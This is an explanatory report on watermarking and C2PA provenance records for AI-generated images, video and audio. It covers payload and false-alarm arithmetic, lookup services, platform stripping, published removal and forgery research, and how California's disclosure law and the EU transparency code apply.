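The encoder gradually settles on patterns that survive the damage, and the decoder learns to recognise them. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe this approach for Google DeepMind's watermark. In simplified notation, the aim is to:

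minimise the average of Loss(Decoder(T(Encoder(x, c))), c), while d(x, Encoder(x, c)) ≤ ε

Here x is the picture, c is the payload, T is the random damage and Loss measures how wrong the guesses are. The condition limits the visible difference d between the original and the marked picture to a small amount, ε.

A larger ε makes the mark sturdier but easier to see. A longer payload makes each bit weaker because fewer pixels are available to carry it. A 512-by-512 image has 262,144 pixels, or about 8,200 per bit for a 32-bit payload but only about 1,900 per bit for a 136-bit one. Real encoders don't divide the image this neatly, but this is roughly why short payloads survive better.

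The small changes that make up a watermark are also harder to hide in a logo with two flat colours than in a picture of rippling water. Gowal and colleagues suggest that a provider can choose not to watermark nearly uniform images. California's Act has no exception for such images, so a provider that left them unwatermarked would still need another disclosure, such as a C2PA record, and would have to argue that a durable disclosure was not feasible.

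A watermark also tends to be robust only to the kinds of damage used in training. A mark trained against cropping but not rotation may disappear when someone straightens a photograph by three degrees. Gowal and colleagues point out that neural networks can be more vulnerable to small rotations than to quarter turns, a weakness many tests would miss.

### Marks added during and after generation

A provider can also add the mark while generating the picture, rather than to a finished picture as in the method just described. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into a picture. In one technique, the provider chooses the starting noise according to a secret pattern. The detector runs the process backwards from the picture to estimate the starting noise, then checks it for the pattern.

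Marking an image during generation can leave its quality untouched, because the software never alters a finished image. But it can make a model's images less varied, and running the generation process backwards to detect the mark is slow. The detector also depends on the particular model, so a company with several generators may need a separate detector for each.

Google chose to watermark pictures after generating them so that one watermark works for all its present and future models. This changes every picture slightly and takes extra time, which Google tries to keep to a single-digit percentage of generation time. Detection speed matters even more, because Google expects detectors to run far more often than the encoders that add the watermark as websites begin checking uploads.

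The Act doesn't favour either method. Adding the watermark after generation is simpler for a small provider, which can add an openly published encoder to its software without retraining its generator.

A decoder can read the same payload from many frames of a video. If it reads a certain bit correctly in 80% of frames, a majority vote over nine frames would be right about 98% of the time if the errors were independent. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real gain is smaller. Audio watermarks change the sound wave and have to survive re-encoding and changes of sample rate. Very short clips may not contain enough signal. Google's *SynthID Detector* explains that a detector can also report where in a recording it found the mark, which would help if someone spliced one AI-generated sentence into a real interview.

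### SynthID and an open alternative

Google's watermark, SynthID, is probably the most widely used. According to PPC Land, Google had applied it to more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio by 19 May 2026. The 2025 paper compared SynthID-O, a version that Google offers to partners, with several published schemes. One of them was Video Seal 1.0, which Meta has released openly and other companies have since built into their products.

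The researchers marked 10,000 photographs and applied 30 common alterations, including crops, rotations, filters, noise and compression. They applied each alteration first at a random strength within a set range, then at its harshest setting. They set each detector's threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked photographs, averaged over the harshest alterations.

| Measure | SynthID-O | Video Seal 1.0 |
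|---|---|---|
| Payload | 136 bits | 256 bits |
| Marks detected, random strength | 99.98% | about 89% |
| Marks detected, harshest strength | 99.72% | about 77% |
| Marks detected, harshest crops, rotations and similar changes | 99.97% | about 52% |
| Marks detected, harshest combinations of alterations | 98.06% | about 31% |
| Payload bits read correctly, random strength | 99.59% | 89.60% |
| Payload bits read correctly, harshest strength | 98.07% | 83.53% |

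A decoder that guessed at random would get 50% of the bits right, so 83.53% is weaker than it looks. SynthID-O also did better on quality, with human raters in a separate study finding fewer visible flaws in its pictures than in those of any competitor.

These results are good evidence that a watermark can survive everyday editing while holding more than 100 bits. They are weaker evidence of the size of SynthID's lead, because Google ran the tests and chose the alterations, and it had designed SynthID to withstand them. Meta also built Video Seal mainly for video, where a decoder can draw on many frames. The tests used ordinary alterations, and someone trying to remove a watermark has better methods.

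### False alarms

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is too high for checking images across the internet. A platform that scanned a billion unmarked images at that rate would wrongly flag a million of them. Detectors need a much stricter threshold, which also makes them miss more genuine marks.

Some detectors decide by counting how many bits match a known pattern. Suppose that the decoder returns n bits from an unmarked picture, that each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the detector requires at least t matches. The false-alarm rate is then:

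rate = [C(n, t) + C(n, t+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n bits match. With 32 bits and a perfect match required, only one of 4,294,967,296 possible strings qualifies, so the false-positive rate is about 2.3 in ten billion. If the detector allows up to two wrong bits, 529 strings qualify: the exact pattern, 32 strings with one error and 496 with two. The rate rises to about 1.2 in ten million, or about 123 false hits in a billion unmarked images. Under the stricter rule, the chance of getting even one false hit in a billion images is 21%.

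If the bits are instead an identifier, an unmarked picture causes a false hit whenever the bits read from it match any identifier in use. C2PA keeps a public list of watermarking and fingerprinting methods for finding lost records, and BlockFact, a company on the list, describes a 32-bit lookup key. Suppose a service has issued a million keys of this length. Even if only exact matches counted, random bits would match an issued key about once in 4,300 tries, or about 233,000 times in a billion unmarked files. Such a service would need a separate test for whether a watermark is present.

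One solution is to reserve part of the payload for a constant shared by every marked file. AIDR Studio, which generates speech, uses an 8-bit constant followed by a 32-bit identifier. Eight bits is short, since one unmarked clip in 256 would match the constant by chance. ImmoStory AI, which makes property videos, uses Video Seal with a 64-bit constant and a 192-bit identifier. A detector could accept up to ten wrong bits in that constant and still wrongly flag only about ten in a billion unmarked videos.

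All these figures assume that the bits behave like fair coin tosses, and Gowal and colleagues warn that they usually don't. In an extreme case, if a decoder always returned its 32 bits as 16 pairs of equal bits, one unmarked picture in 65,536 would match a pattern made of such pairs, instead of one in 4.3 billion.

Google instead compares a picture's detection score with the scores of a large sample of unmarked pictures:

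p = (1 + number of unmarked samples that score at least as high) / (number of samples + 1)

A small p means that unmarked pictures rarely score so high. This method requires no assumptions about individual bits, but it needs a lot of data. With 9,999 samples, the smallest possible p is 1 in 10,000. Supporting a false-alarm rate of 1.2 in ten million would take about eight million unmarked pictures, and they would have to resemble the ones people check.

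### Fitting California's fields into a payload

A provider could try to write California's required fields directly into the watermark. The table shows how many bits these fields would take for flood.jpg, first as ordinary text at eight bits per character and then as compact codes.

| Field | As text | As a code |
|---|---|---|
| Provider ("Example Labs") | 96 | 20, enough for about a million providers |
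| System ("Imagemaker") | 80 | 10, enough for 1,024 systems per provider |
| Version ("December 2026 release") | 168 | 12, enough for 4,096 releases |
| Time ("5 December 2026, 14:03 UTC") | 208 | 32, counting seconds for 136 years |
| Identifier ("7f3a91c2") | 64 | 48 |
| "Created" or "altered" | 56 | 1 |
| Assistive purpose, from 2029 ("no") | 16 | 1 |
| Total | 688 | 124 |

The text is far too long for either scheme. The codes would just fit into SynthID-O's 136 bits, so a watermark can hold the required information in coded form. But interpreting the codes requires a table showing that, for example, provider 40,213 is Example Labs, and somebody would have to maintain that table for every provider, system and version. C2PA's list assigns numbers to watermarking methods, not to AI companies or their generators.

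Errors are a bigger problem, because a single uncorrected one could change "created" to "altered" or move the date by 68 years. The codes leave 12 spare bits for error correction, so the provider could guarantee to correct only one error. Correcting two would require distinguishing the 9,317 ways a 136-bit payload can contain two errors or fewer, and 12 bits can distinguish only 4,096. In Google's harshest tests, SynthID-O misread an average of 2.6 bits out of 136.

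Storing only a 48-bit identifier would leave 88 bits for error correction, enough for a standard method called a BCH code to repair up to eleven wrong bits. Video Seal's 256 bits can hold all the coded fields and substantial error correction. But in the harshest tests, Video Seal misread an average of 42 bits, more than error correction in the remaining space could reliably repair.

For this reason, providers that want a watermark to lead to detailed information usually embed only an identifier and keep the details in a record elsewhere.

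### Soft bindings

C2PA calls a watermark or fingerprint that leads to a stored record a soft binding. (The hard binding is the hash that matches only one exact file.) To make one for flood.jpg, Example Labs' software would:

1. choose an identifier and embed it in the pixels
2. write the identifier and the name of the watermarking method into the C2PA record
3. hash the marked picture and sign the record
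4. put the record in the file and save a copy in an online store

The order matters because embedding a watermark changes the pixels. If the software signed first, its own watermark would break the hash.

Suppose someone posts a screenshot of flood.jpg. The screenshot has no C2PA record, but a reader's software may still find the watermark. The software sends the identifier and the method's name to a lookup service, which returns the label of the matching record. It then downloads the record and checks the signature. C2PA gives a similar example, in which a web browser recovers the record for an AI-made picture of a monument destroyed by a flood, and the viewer learns that the scene is fictitious.

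The recovered record is weaker evidence than one that arrives intact inside the file. The screenshot's bytes differ from the original's, so the file hash doesn't match. The signature still shows that Example Labs issued the record, but only the watermark connects the record to this picture. If someone added a stranded car before taking the screenshot, the record would describe the scene without the car. C2PA suggests storing a fingerprint of the original in the record and comparing it with the picture being checked. This also helps catch a watermark copied onto an unrelated picture.

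A soft binding strengthens the argument that a bare number counts as a "link" under the Act, but only if the reader's software can identify which lookup service to query. In early November 2026, C2PA's list had 57 entries (48 for watermarks and nine for fingerprints), but only nine of the 57 included the address of a lookup service. The providers behind other entries may publicise their services elsewhere, but general-purpose reading software couldn't find those services from the list alone.

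Software also has to know which decoder to run. Trying all 48 watermark decoders on every picture would be slow, and each decoder would add its own false alarms. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using TrustMark with C2PA* describes using TrustMark, Adobe's openly published image watermark, as a signpost, with a short payload used only to identify the other watermark in the picture. The initiative, which Adobe founded to promote Content Credentials, has demonstrated this with Digimarc, a watermarking company. Its *Digital watermarking for interoperable and durable Content Credentials* reports that one browser extension recognised both Adobe's and Digimarc's watermarks and fetched the right records.

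### Who runs the lookup service and what it reveals

C2PA specifies how software should query a lookup service but leaves others to run it. The AI provider, the watermark's developer or a news organisation could do so. Adobe runs one for TrustMark and documents it in *CAI Soft binding resolution API*. California's Act doesn't mention lookup services, but a provider that relies on one to convey the required fields has to make sure it stays online. The unresolved question of what makes a website "permanent" also applies to lookup services.

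By default, the service returns the whole chain of records for a file, not just the latest one. If an earlier record contains a prompt or a photographer's name, anyone who can read the watermark and query the service may get that too. Platforms sometimes protect a user's privacy by stripping metadata, and a soft binding can undo that protection.

Identifiers also need to be hard to guess. If Example Labs numbered its files 1, 2, 3 and so on, a stranger could request each number in turn and download every record. With a billion stored records, a guess would succeed about once in 281,000 attempts if the identifiers were random 48-bit numbers, but about once in four if they were random 32-bit numbers.

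As with any link, each query also shows the operator that somebody is interested in a particular file. C2PA's query format supports user sign-in, which could tie the query to an account. C2PA also lets a reader upload the picture itself if the software can't extract the identifier. A journalist who did this with an unpublished photograph would be sending it to a company that might be the subject of the story. The Act's privacy limits on verification tools may not apply to a lookup service that the provider doesn't control.

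C2PA describes an optional shared database for finding the right service, built on a distributed ledger, the kind of technology behind cryptocurrencies. The database links each watermark identifier to the address of a service that holds the record, so readers would not have to ask every service in turn. But entries on such ledgers are usually public and hard to delete, so outsiders might be able to see how many files a small provider registers and when.

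### What generators embed in late 2026

The table shows the practices of four providers. OpenAI and Google are much larger than the other two, which are examples of how a small company can use an open watermark.

| Provider | Content | What it embeds | What the watermark leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Images | Content Credentials and SynthID | OpenAI's checker, which may give the model and time |
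| OpenAI | Audio | SynthID | The same |
| Google | Images, video and audio | SynthID | Google's detector |
| ImmoStory AI | Video | A C2PA record and Video Seal | The original C2PA record |
| AIDR Studio | Speech | A C2PA record and Sony's SilentCipher watermark | The original C2PA record |

OpenAI began adding Content Credentials to images in 2024 and SynthID watermarks in May 2026, and extended SynthID to audio in July, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). OpenAI says it combines the two because metadata holds more detail, while a watermark may survive when the metadata doesn't.

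In May, *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026) reported that Google was also widening its support for Content Credentials across Search, Gemini, Chrome, its Pixel phones and its cloud service. By then, the speech company ElevenLabs, the Korean internet company Kakao and the chipmaker NVIDIA had also adopted SynthID. Adobe has registered watermarks for images, video and audio with C2PA, and Microsoft has registered two that together cover the same media. Registration shows that a method exists and that its owner wants others to recognise it, but not which products use it.

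SynthID is not on C2PA's list, so although OpenAI's images have both a C2PA record and a watermark, there is no public way to get from the watermark back to the record. If flood.jpg had come from ChatGPT and a user took a screenshot of it, the screenshot would lose the C2PA record but probably keep the watermark. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, a check would then return whether it detected the watermark. The result also has fields for the model and the generation time, but either can be empty, and both are empty in the guide's examples. It has no field for a unique identifier. OpenAI also cautions that the signal alone doesn't show whether its tools generated the content or only edited it.

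So after a screenshot, a reader might learn only one of California's required fields, the provider's name. The durability criterion seems to apply to the disclosure that conveys the fields, and a mark that has lost most of them is no longer that disclosure. OpenAI could argue instead that compliance should be judged on the file as delivered, where the two marks together make a disclosure that is both complete and hard to remove. It would find it difficult to argue that a more durable disclosure isn't feasible, because SynthID-O has room for an identifier and much smaller companies already run lookup services. Nor could it rely on the cost of storing billions of records, now that SB 1000 has removed the words "and reasonable".

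The question is more direct for OpenAI's audio, since the watermark is the only mark in the file. C2PA records can be embedded in MP3 and WAV files, so OpenAI couldn't easily claim that a fuller disclosure is infeasible for those formats. The audio disclosure appears to lack required fields even before anyone edits the file, unless the watermark leads to information that the public checker doesn't display.

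OpenAI also excludes some models that it plans to retire soon, including gpt-image-1.5, from its general promise to mark content made through its developer interface. The Act has no exception for generators that will soon be retired, so if these models still produce images for the public in California, the images need some kind of disclosure.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (June 2026) calls for a similar combination of marks. Signing is voluntary, and the Code is meant to help providers comply with the marking duty in Article 50(2) of the AI Act. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the duty has applied since 2 August to new systems and since 2 December to those on the market before August. OpenAI has signed the Code.

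No single technique currently meets all four of the AI Act's requirements for marks, which are effectiveness, interoperability, robustness and reliability, as Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, puts it. The Code therefore requires at least two machine-readable layers in most cases:

- digitally signed and time-stamped metadata recording whether the content is "AI-generated or manipulated"
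- an imperceptible watermark

Fingerprinting and logging generated content are optional. One layer is enough for generators inside closed physical products, which might include talking toys, and for free-form text, which can't hold metadata. Text of more than 200 tokens (about 150 English words) needs a watermark. California leaves text out, which OpenAI's results suggest is understandable. With the detection threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text, OpenAI's standard text watermark was detectable in 69.0% of Spanish samples and 42.2% of Romanian ones.

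The Code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC (2026), the news industry's standards body, considers it the only technology that fits the description of the metadata layer. For watermarks, signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detection systems interoperable. They can use a standard interface that sends each query to the right detector, a publicly readable signpost in the content, a shared detector run by a group of signatories, or another solution that works comparably well. Any of these would also help platforms in California, which otherwise have no general way to know whose watermark to look for.

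The Code protects marks already in a file more strictly than California's law does. According to CEPIC's *European AI Office Releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), signatories' AI systems must keep existing metadata, as far as technically feasible, when they transform a user-supplied file. WITNESS unsuccessfully asked California to adopt a similar rule for minor edits.

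In August, the chairs of the group that drafted the Code's marking rules said the rules were "aligned" with California's Act, in a statement published by Senator Josh Becker's office. That fairly describes the general approach, but a provider that did only what the Code requires could still break California's law.

| Issue | Mandatory under the European Code | California |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the record | Whether AI generated or manipulated the content | Provider, system, version, time, identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content |
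| Number of layers | Usually two | None specified |
| Signature and timestamp | Both, where the system has access to the time | Neither by name |
| Watermark that leads to the full record | No | Not by name, but useful for durability |
| Generator in a closed physical product | One layer is enough | No special rule |

A provider that uses C2PA for the European metadata layer can easily supply the missing fields, since a C2PA record has a place for each. The provider also has to disclose edits that European rules exempt, such as generated fill.

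Durability is harder, because the Code lets a provider comply with a watermark that signals only that AI was involved, with the metadata holding the rest. If someone strips the metadata, the watermark still serves its main purpose under the Code, but most of the fields California requires are gone. A provider that wants one system for both markets should put an identifier in the watermark and keep the signed record in a store that other companies' software can query. Logging is optional under the Code, but in practice a provider that also serves California almost has to do some form of it.

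## How easily disclosures are lost, removed or forged

Pairing a signed record with a watermark makes a disclosure more durable, but the Act requires one that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", as far as is technically feasible. Nothing in a digital file is permanent, because anyone who has the file can overwrite every pixel. In practice, a provider therefore has to make the disclosure extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with, and the Act doesn't specify for whom. Anyone can easily delete metadata. A good watermark is hard to remove for someone with only a phone, but much easier for an engineer with the right software. The word "extraordinarily" suggests that stopping casual users is not enough.

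The phrase also covers some threats better than others. A disclosure that disappears when a platform drops records from uploaded files can hardly be "extraordinarily difficult to remove", even if the platform didn't mean to remove it. Changing "created" to "altered" in the record for flood.jpg is clearly tampering, but putting a false AI mark on a real photograph probably isn't, because the photograph had no disclosure to tamper with.

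### Accidental loss on platforms

For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora app, confirmed that the file had Content Credentials naming OpenAI as the issuer, and posted it on eight social platforms with the default settings. None of the eight kept the record or let users see it. Only YouTube showed any notice, "Altered or synthetic content", and viewers had to open the video's description to find it. YouTube's owner, Google, sits on C2PA's steering committee, so ignorance of the standard can't explain the result.

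The reporters tested only one clip, so their results don't show how the platforms treat photographs or other file types. They also couldn't check whether OpenAI's invisible watermark had survived, because only OpenAI had the detector at the time.

Indicator, a publication about digital deception, ran a larger audit the same autumn. It published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. In March 2026 Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved.

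| Platform | AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Labels are an imperfect measure of whether a record survives. A platform can read a record, label the post and then discard the record, or it can keep the record and show users nothing. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

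Some of the failures began with the generator. Meta's AI tool apparently added no Content Credentials and instead marked its images with the source-type field maintained by IPTC, the news industry's standards body. According to IPTC, Instagram recognised some of these images but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, evidently because they were not reading the field. An image can therefore go unlabelled even when its provider uses a recognised standard.

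Indicator had not listed a newer audit of platforms by mid-October 2026, so comparable figures from after the Act took effect are lacking. The August letter from WITNESS on broken records contained no such figures.

The criterion concerns how hard the disclosure is to remove, and a provider that relies on metadata alone has known since at least 2025 that an ordinary upload can remove it. The provider could still argue that when a platform strips a record, the platform is at fault and not the disclosure. That argument will be stronger from January 2027, when large platforms will be barred from knowingly stripping provenance data.

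### Deliberate removal of watermarks

Good watermarks usually survive an upload, so anyone who wants to remove one has to change the picture itself. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 image watermarks against 34 ways of damaging or removing them. The tests used 1,000 pictures from a collection of photographs and 1,000 from a collection of AI-generated images, and processed more than 2.8 million images in all. The main comparison set each detector to wrongly flag one unmarked picture in 10,000.

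| Change to the picture | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Moderate compression, blur, brightness changes or small crops | Many modern watermarks survive |
| Rotation by 30 degrees | Many otherwise sturdy watermarks fail |
| Software designed to remove watermarks | Most watermarks fail, often with little visible change |
| Re-creating the picture with a generative model | Most watermarks added after generation fail; some added during generation survive |

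No watermark withstood every kind of damage. The researchers also compared 24 watermarks on pictures of different sizes, averaging the results over 39 kinds of damage. Detectors found 59% of the marks in the smallest pictures (299 by 299 pixels) and 72.5% in the largest (2,040 by 1,300). These averages overstate how well the watermarks would survive deliberate removal, because someone trying to remove a mark will choose the most effective method available.

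Loss of quality deters people from removing watermarks less than one might hope. When a generative model re-creates a picture, small details change, but some of the results scored higher than the watermarked originals on automatic quality measures. The changed details matter to someone who needs an exact copy, such as a person stealing an artist's work, but someone spreading a false picture of a flood only needs it to be convincing.

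For California's purposes, detection rates also overstate how much of the disclosure survives. With a 100-bit watermark and the benchmark's false-alarm rate, a detector can report a mark even if it misreads 31 of the bits. That many errors would make a 48-bit identifier unrecoverable. The provider's software could still detect the mark, but without the identifier nobody could tell which file it belonged to or look up the version or time.

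The winning entry in a watermark-removal competition at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference erased nearly all the image watermarks with minimal loss of quality, and another research team did much the same to watermarks in recorded speech. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), cites both results and concludes that sophisticated people can remove even the best current watermarks.

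The word "sophisticated" may not stay accurate for long. The Washington Post found that websites offering to strip the visible logo from Sora videos appeared within weeks of the app's release. If someone offers a similar tool for removing invisible watermarks, its users will need no special skill. However, the WARP benchmark did not include Google's SynthID, and attacks that work against published watermarks may not work against one whose detector is harder to study.

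Watermarks can also disappear without an attack. Young and colleagues cite research in which editing a picture with AI broke watermarks designed to survive ordinary damage. Abud and colleagues found that, for most watermarks, applying the same one twice erased the first mark, although different watermarks interfered with each other much less.

The second finding creates a problem under the Act when Brushwork adds a stranded car to flood.jpg. If Brushwork uses the same open watermark as Example Labs, embedding the required disclosure will probably erase Example Labs' identifier. Brushwork can limit the damage by listing flood.jpg as an ingredient in its signed record and saving that record in a lookup service. Watermarks that use secret keys can also survive a second application if the two companies use different keys.

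### Nikon's valid signatures on false pictures

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs with C2PA records. Within about a week Adam Horshack, a user of a photography forum, found that a flaw in one shooting mode let him get a valid signature for a picture the camera had not taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that he later did the same with a wholly AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane.

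Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service, according to a customer notice reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*. The suspension only stopped people from installing new certificates, so cameras that already had one could still sign pictures. Nikon then announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, but heise online's *Photo news* reported that some verification websites kept accepting the false pictures. Revocation works only if the software that reads a record checks whether the certificate is still valid.

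Revocation also affects honest users. A photographer who had spent those weeks taking real pictures with the camera had the same kind of certificate as Horshack, and lost it too when all the certificates were revoked.

Horshack got the camera itself to sign a picture it should have rejected, without breaking the cryptography. An AI provider faces the same risk wherever false information can enter its signing software. Young and colleagues consider the risk fairly low when a company generates and signs files on its own well-protected servers. The risk is much higher when the software runs on a user's computer, because the owner can usually modify the program that writes the record. If Example Labs sold Imagemaker as a desktop program that signed pictures offline, a determined customer might get the company's signature on almost anything.

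### Real pictures with AI marks

Forgery can also make a real picture look synthetic. One way is to run a real photograph through a generator so that it gains the generator's watermark. Young and colleagues describe a subtler method, in which a person uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit to the photograph. The tool correctly records that it altered the picture, and the person then presents that record as evidence that the whole scene is fake.

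Nothing in that record is false, so neither a signature nor a stronger watermark would prevent the deception. California's "altered" field helps only a little, because the Act doesn't require the record to show which part changed. If an AI tool removed a litter bin from the edge of a photograph of police beating a man, the required fields would be the same as if it had added the police. Young and colleagues recommend showing viewers the edited region and, where possible, a thumbnail of the original. C2PA records can store both, and a provider that includes them makes this deception much less effective.

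Someone can also copy a watermark from one picture to another. Young and colleagues call this difficult but possible, especially with machine learning. If the watermark from flood.jpg were copied onto a real photograph of a riot, a detector would find a genuine identifier and could retrieve Example Labs' record for flood.jpg. The file hash in that record would not match the photograph, but it would not match an innocent screenshot of flood.jpg either, so a mismatch alone does not show forgery. Comparing the photograph with a stored fingerprint or thumbnail of flood.jpg would reveal the forgery.

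### Whether forgery is worse than removal

A missing record only leaves viewers uncertain, but a forged one misleads them and damages trust in genuine records. After the Nikon case, a newspaper editor had reason to doubt even genuine signatures from a Z6 III. Once people know that AI marks can be forged, a politician can more easily dismiss a real recording of themselves, and opponents can more easily dismiss a genuine AI mark on a fabricated video that helps them.

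Still, removal may do more total harm than forgery at present, because it is easier and is usually all that a deceiver needs. Most real photographs have no provenance record, so an AI picture without one does not stand out. If 100 of 1,000 pictures are AI-made and have lost their marks, and none of the 900 real ones has a record, an unmarked picture has a 10% chance of being AI-made. If 800 of the real ones have signed camera records, only 200 pictures are unmarked, and half of those are AI-made.

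When a missing record is a reason for suspicion, a deceiver has more to gain from forging a camera signature. California's rules for cameras and phones, which start in 2028, push in that direction, so they should make removing a record less useful and forging one more tempting. Weaknesses like Nikon's will then matter more than they did in 2025.

### What combining methods achieves

Young and colleagues compared signed records, watermarks and fingerprints, alone and together. Their ratings on three points were:

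| Method | Resists forgery | Survives platform processing | Resists deliberate removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed record | Yes | No | No |
| Watermark | No | Yes | No |
| Fingerprint | Yes | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Signed record and watermark | Yes | Yes | No |
| All three | Yes | Yes | No |

The last column matters most for California, because even all three methods together do not resist deliberate removal. Rating fingerprints as resistant to forgery seems generous, since, according to the study's own appendix, someone can alter a picture so that its fingerprint matches another picture's.

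The researchers also listed what a checker might find if a provider used all three methods and linked them in its databases. For example, the record might be intact, broken or missing, and the watermark might be readable, unreadable or linked to a record that had disappeared. They identified 60 combinations of results, 20 of which gave high confidence that the file was unchanged and that the provider's statements were the original ones. They worked these out by logic and did not test real files, so the figures don't mean that a third of checks would succeed.

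All 20 combinations require the file to match the hash in a signed record, which can be inside the file or in a stored copy that the watermark leads to. If someone only deletes the metadata from flood.jpg, the watermark leads back to the record, the hash matches and the checker can be confident. A screenshot gives only a low-confidence result, even if the watermark still leads to the record, because its hash can't match.

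The study recommends that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results, or at least clearly separate the others. Showing only high-confidence results would protect people from copied watermarks, but most screenshots and recompressed uploads would then produce no result, even if their watermarks were still readable. Clear separation seems better for California, because the law is meant to tell people where a picture came from. A message such as "This resembles a picture Example Labs' system made on 5 December, but someone has changed the file" would be accurate and useful.

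Microsoft co-founded C2PA and has an interest in solutions built around it, so its preference for signed records is unsurprising. That interest also makes its low rating of every method's resistance to removal more credible, because the rating includes the combination Microsoft recommends.

### Is watermarking "in its infancy"?

Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought everyday software could easily strip watermarks, and in June 2026 they called the technology "in its infancy". Senator Becker said some marks could not withstand compression, added noise or file conversion, among other things. In its findings, as CalMatters reproduces them, the Legislature more mildly calls provenance technology "still developing".

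The staff's description is out of date for ordinary editing. In the WARP benchmark, which includes a watermark published in 2007, older methods fail under most kinds of damage, but many recent ones tolerate moderate compression and blur. Google's tests of SynthID support the same conclusion. Heavy compression or a 30-degree rotation can still destroy a watermark, though few people post photographs rotated that far.

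The description is fairer for deliberate attacks and forgery, and it also fits the lack of common standards. "Still developing" is the better summary, and it gives less support to a provider arguing that watermarking is too immature to use at all.

### How far the feasibility clause lowers the standard

Young and colleagues cite California's durability criterion as an example of legislation calling for measures that "are not technically feasible". They wrote this in January 2026, before SB 1000 added tampering to the criterion. Microsoft benefits from a lenient reading because it makes image generators, but the removal experiments support its factual claim. If "extraordinarily difficult" means difficult even for a skilled attacker, no current image watermark has been shown to qualify.

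The feasibility clause ("to the extent") is better read as requiring providers to use the best available method, even though the standard itself is impossible to meet.

Which watermark is best depends on the threat. In the WARP benchmark, one of the sturdiest watermarks was also among the most visible, and another was almost invisible but more vulnerable. A latent disclosure has to stay hidden from people, so a provider doesn't have to strengthen its watermark until it spoils the picture.

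Some watermarks added during generation survived re-creation by a generative model, which destroyed most other watermarks, and they had little effect on picture quality. Gaussian Shading, one of the sturdier ones, also holds 256 bits, enough for an identifier with error correction. A prosecutor could argue that a company with a suitable generator must use such a watermark, even if detecting it is slow and expensive, because SB 1000 removed cost as an excuse. The company could answer that the method doesn't work with its model or with photographs that users upload for editing. If true, that would be a good answer, but only for the files it applies to.

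At a minimum, a provider of ordinary images should probably combine a signed record with a watermark that leads back to it, as some small companies already do. This doesn't apply to content that can't hold a good watermark, such as purely black-and-white drawings, for which Young and colleagues report that robust methods are lacking.

The Act doesn't say who must prove what is feasible. Under California's general rule, each side must prove the facts essential to its own claim or defence, but feasibility could be part of either. The feasibility clause opens the sentence that creates the duty, which suggests that the Attorney General must prove that a better disclosure was possible. But courts often expect a party that relies on an exception to prove it, and the provider has the best information about its own system.

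The burden of proof may matter less when competitors already use a stronger method on similar content. The Attorney General could show that they do, and the provider would then have to explain why it couldn't. A novel product with no close competitors would be harder to judge, so the burden of proof could decide the case.

Courts would also have to choose a date for the comparison. The fairest is the day the provider made the file, since the provider can't strengthen marks in pictures people have already downloaded. If someone releases an easy removal tool in 2028, flood.jpg should not become unlawful retroactively. But Example Labs would have to use a stronger watermark in new pictures once one was available.

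## How disclosures are read: verification tools and platforms

People can't see a latent disclosure, so they need software to read it. The Act requires providers to offer a free verification tool that anyone can use to check a file. From 1 January 2027, it also requires large online platforms to show users the provenance data they find in the files people post.

### From detection to verification

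The "disclosure verification tool," which replaced the "AI detection tool," only has to read embedded marks, not judge whether a picture looks synthetic. Nvidia's Synthetic Video Detector, by contrast, looks for statistical traces common in AI-made video and scores each frame, according to the European Broadcasting Union's site EBU Spotlight (2026).

SB 942 already required an embedded disclosure that the provider's tool could detect, so the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, exaggerated when it told the California Legislature that the change shifted the duty from "passive detection to active and embedded disclosure". The new name matters mostly for files that have lost their marks. Both versions of the law require a tool that lets a user "assess" whether the provider's system made a file. Under the old name, a prosecutor could have argued that a tool that missed unmarked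 output failed this requirement, but the new name makes that argument much weaker.

Section 22757.2, which CalMatters reproduces, requires a tool that:

- is free and publicly accessible
- lets a user assess whether the provider's system created an image, video or recording, or altered it beyond a minor modification
- outputs any system provenance data it detects (data about the generating system or authenticity that can't reasonably be linked to a user)
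- "allows a user to upload content or provide" a web address
- works when other software calls it, so that users needn't visit the provider's website

The provider must also collect feedback on how well the tool works and use what is relevant in any attempt to improve it.

The fourth item is ambiguous because it uses "or". A provider could argue that a tool that accepts only uploads is enough. But allowing users to do one thing or another normally means letting them choose, which would require the tool to accept both uploads and web addresses. Meta's tool accepts both. OpenAI's instructions describe only uploads, so its compliance may depend on which reading is correct.

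SB 1000 added two freedoms for providers, one of which is to place reasonable limits on access to the tool to prevent malicious misuse. With unlimited access, someone could remove a watermark by blurring a picture slightly, checking it, and repeating until the tool finds nothing. OpenAI strictly limits the number of automated checks, and its developer guide tells customers not to use repeated queries for this purpose.

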